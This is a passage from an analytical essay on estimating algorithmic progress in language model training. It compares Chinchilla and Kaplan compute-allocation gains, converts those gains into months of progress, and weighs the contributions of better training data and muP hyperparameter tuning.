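| How the developer divides $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP | Parameters | Tokens | Gain, rounded coefficients | Gain, corrected coefficients |
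|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's rule, full budget | 50 billion | 43 billion | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Kaplan's rule, halved budget | 30 billion | 72 billion | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-3's ratio of 1.7 tokens per parameter | 36 billion | 61 billion | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 300 billion tokens | 7.2 billion | 300 billion | 1.01 | 1.05 |

Correcting the coefficients lowers the 3.7 to 2.4. (Both figures start from the old method's budget. Starting from the new method's, the gain is about 7 with the rounded coefficients and 3 with the corrected ones.)

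The last row matters most, because the usual 300 billion tokens happen to be close to the best allocation at this budget. OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 used $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, almost the same budget. It had less than a seventh of the parameters that Kaplan's rule recommends and was trained on about seven times as much text as the rule recommends. Chinchilla's allocation would have saved OpenAI only about 6% of the compute for that model.

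Gundlach and colleagues do not know which recipe developers used, so the 3.7 is best read as a comparison of two published rules. It is too high as an estimate of what developers saved on a model of this size. The waste was larger in the biggest models, such as GPT-3 and PaLM, which used 25 to 190 times as much compute.

Changing the 3.7 would not change the total of 3,360, because the team compared LSTMs with well-allocated Transformers and then used M to split the result into two steps. It never trained a Transformer with Kaplan's allocation. With a gain of 2.4 for Chinchilla, the step from LSTMs to Transformers would rise from 352 to about 550, and Chinchilla's share would fall from 16% to about 11%. With the 1.05 from the table's last row, Chinchilla's share would be under 1%.

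### Chinchilla in months of progress

Forecasters often express a gain as the time it would take at the average rate of progress. With a halving time of $T$ months, a $G$-fold gain equals $T\log_2 G$ months of progress.

| Gain from Chinchilla | Where it comes from | Months at a halving time of 8 | Months at halving times of 5 to 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | Ho and colleagues, final version, GPT-2's scale | 2.6 | 1.6 to 4.5 |
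| 1.6 | The same, PaLM's scale | 5.4 | 3.4 to 9.5 |
| 2.4 | Gundlach and colleagues' calculation, corrected | 10 | 6 to 18 |
| 3.7 | Gundlach and colleagues, as published | 15 | 9 to 26 |
| 4 | Ho and colleagues, March 2024, PaLM's scale | 16 | 10 to 28 |

Epoch AI's summary page still gives 8 to 16 months, but the final version of the paper it summarizes implies about 3 to 5 months.

Converting a gain into months of progress is less useful when the pace of progress is less certain. Ho's best guess in 2026, which includes improvements made after the main training, is a tenfold gain per year. At that pace, a 1.6-fold gain is worth about two and a half months. Whitfill's first-pass argument implies a pace nine times slower than the 8-month halving, at which the same gain would be worth four years.

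### Progress relative to what?

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the older method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained on growing compute budgets. The gain from these models grows by about 63% a year when they are compared with LSTMs, but the same models show a constant gain of 2 over ordinary Transformers, so measured progress is zero.

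The same is true of Chinchilla's gain, which grows when measured against Kaplan's rule but not against a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. If budgets grow by a factor of 4.1 a year, the gain under the M formula rises from 3.7 to 5.8 in one year, even with no new discoveries. Using Kaplan's rule as the baseline therefore means attributing more progress to Chinchilla every year, even though developers stopped following that rule long ago, if they ever did.

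In notes for Forethought published in August 2026, Tillman works out how much algorithmic progress remains when compute does not grow. He uses the earlier figure of a 21,400-fold efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025, which implies a doubling about every 7 months. For models held at $10^{18}$ FLOP, the same study implies only a 155-fold gain, or a doubling every 13 months. Nearly all of that gain comes from the move to Transformers. Chinchilla contributes almost nothing because M is just 1.07 at that budget.

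Tillman suspects that the share of scale-dependent gains is larger than Gundlach and colleagues found. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of 2, but one other paper estimates a factor of 7 at $10^{22}$ FLOP and another estimates 20 at $10^{20}$ FLOP, and in both the gain grows with compute. The estimates differ too much to give a reliable figure, but a larger gain for mixture-of-experts would reduce Chinchilla's share of the total.

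*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* calls the 8-month halving mostly an artifact of the method. If developers adopt Transformers once and then only add compute, the statistical fit still shows continuing algorithmic progress. The post guesses that changes to the learning algorithm since 2018, beyond the Transformer itself, improved efficiency by less than a factor of 10 in total.

### Better data

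The other main explanation is that most of the progress came from better training text. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argued for this view, and Ho's 2026 essay takes it up. Developers moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text, and increasingly to text written by other models. In the essay's example, a smaller model learned from a larger one called BERT and kept 97% of its abilities with 3% of the training compute. Such figures usually overstate the savings because they leave out the compute for the larger model.

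Ho thinks both data and scale-dependent methods matter, and doubts that either explains all the progress. For example, models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods whose gains depend on larger budgets.

Gundlach and colleagues could not have detected much of the effect of better text, because they trained and tested all their models on the same collection of web text. They cite a comparison of training datasets in which most common web collections were within a factor of 3 of each other in compute efficiency, while the best improved it by a factor of 10.

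The first experiment to vary both text and methods came in September 2026. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a public model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of them, with budgets of up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions, because losses on different text are not comparable. Newer text was worth a factor of 12.0 and newer recipes a factor of 3.7. (This 3.7 has nothing to do with the 3.7 for Chinchilla.)

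Multiplying the separate compute gains overstates the combined gain, as it did with the Transformer components. The product of 12.0 and 3.7 is 44, but Patel and Han's joint measurement of 1.57 times a year comes to only about 15 over six years. They describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because adding a text effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores, but independent effects on scores do not imply that the compute gains multiply.

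The result is good evidence that training text mattered more than training recipes for small models on these tests, but it depends heavily on the choice of tests. Models trained on the Pile, a large collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than models trained on the much smaller 2019 collection, probably because little of that material helps with everyday English questions.

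The experiment's result may also not carry over to the largest models. Patel and Han suggest that small models gain more from filtering because they have little capacity to spare for bad text, while many advances in model design mainly made large training runs possible. Tillman cites a paper that found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until training on unfiltered text works best. If so, the data share at the frontier is smaller than in this experiment, though developers also improve their text in ways the experiment did not cover, such as paying experts to write it.

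### Why muP has no share

These studies leave muP out because of how they measure progress. Ho and colleagues' formula combines everything that improved over time into a single trend. If developers tuned large models better in 2023 than in 2019, the trend includes the benefit, but the fit cannot separate it from other improvements.

The experiments deliberately remove the benefit of tuning. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a separate learning-rate rule for each type of network, so that the LSTM and the older Transformer were about as well tuned as the modern one. Patel and Han swept learning rates at three model sizes and two ratios of tokens to parameters, then fitted a rule for most of their recipes, but for the 2025 recipe they used the rates its developers had published. These choices make the test of architectures and text fair, but they also give a 2019 recipe better settings than a developer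 might have found in 2019.

Patel and Han also searched for the best model size for each combination of recipe and text, so their figures exclude Chinchilla's gain too. Their factor of 3.7 for recipes measures the effect of changes other than allocation and most of the tuning.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* mentions tuning but assumes that developers' settings were always close to the best, except for the mistake in Kaplan's rule. If so, muP's gain in the final model would be close to zero. The post offers no evidence for this assumption, and in Lingle's tests at 10 billion parameters, a learning rate four times too low wasted about two thirds of the compute.

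To estimate muP's share of algorithmic progress, researchers would have to train large models with the settings developers would have used without it, which developers rarely publish. Small experiments are a poor substitute because a good learning rate is easy to find at 3.6 million parameters and only becomes hard to find as the model grows.

The totals don't show how much compute better tuning saved either. Ho and colleagues' 22,000 is 6.5 times Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360, and better tuning could explain part of that difference, along with better text and longer contexts. But on a logarithmic scale, even a twofold gain from muP would be only 7% of the 22,000, and CompleteP's 1.13-fold gain would be about 1%. Both would be too small to detect in an estimate whose interval runs from 190 to 17 million.
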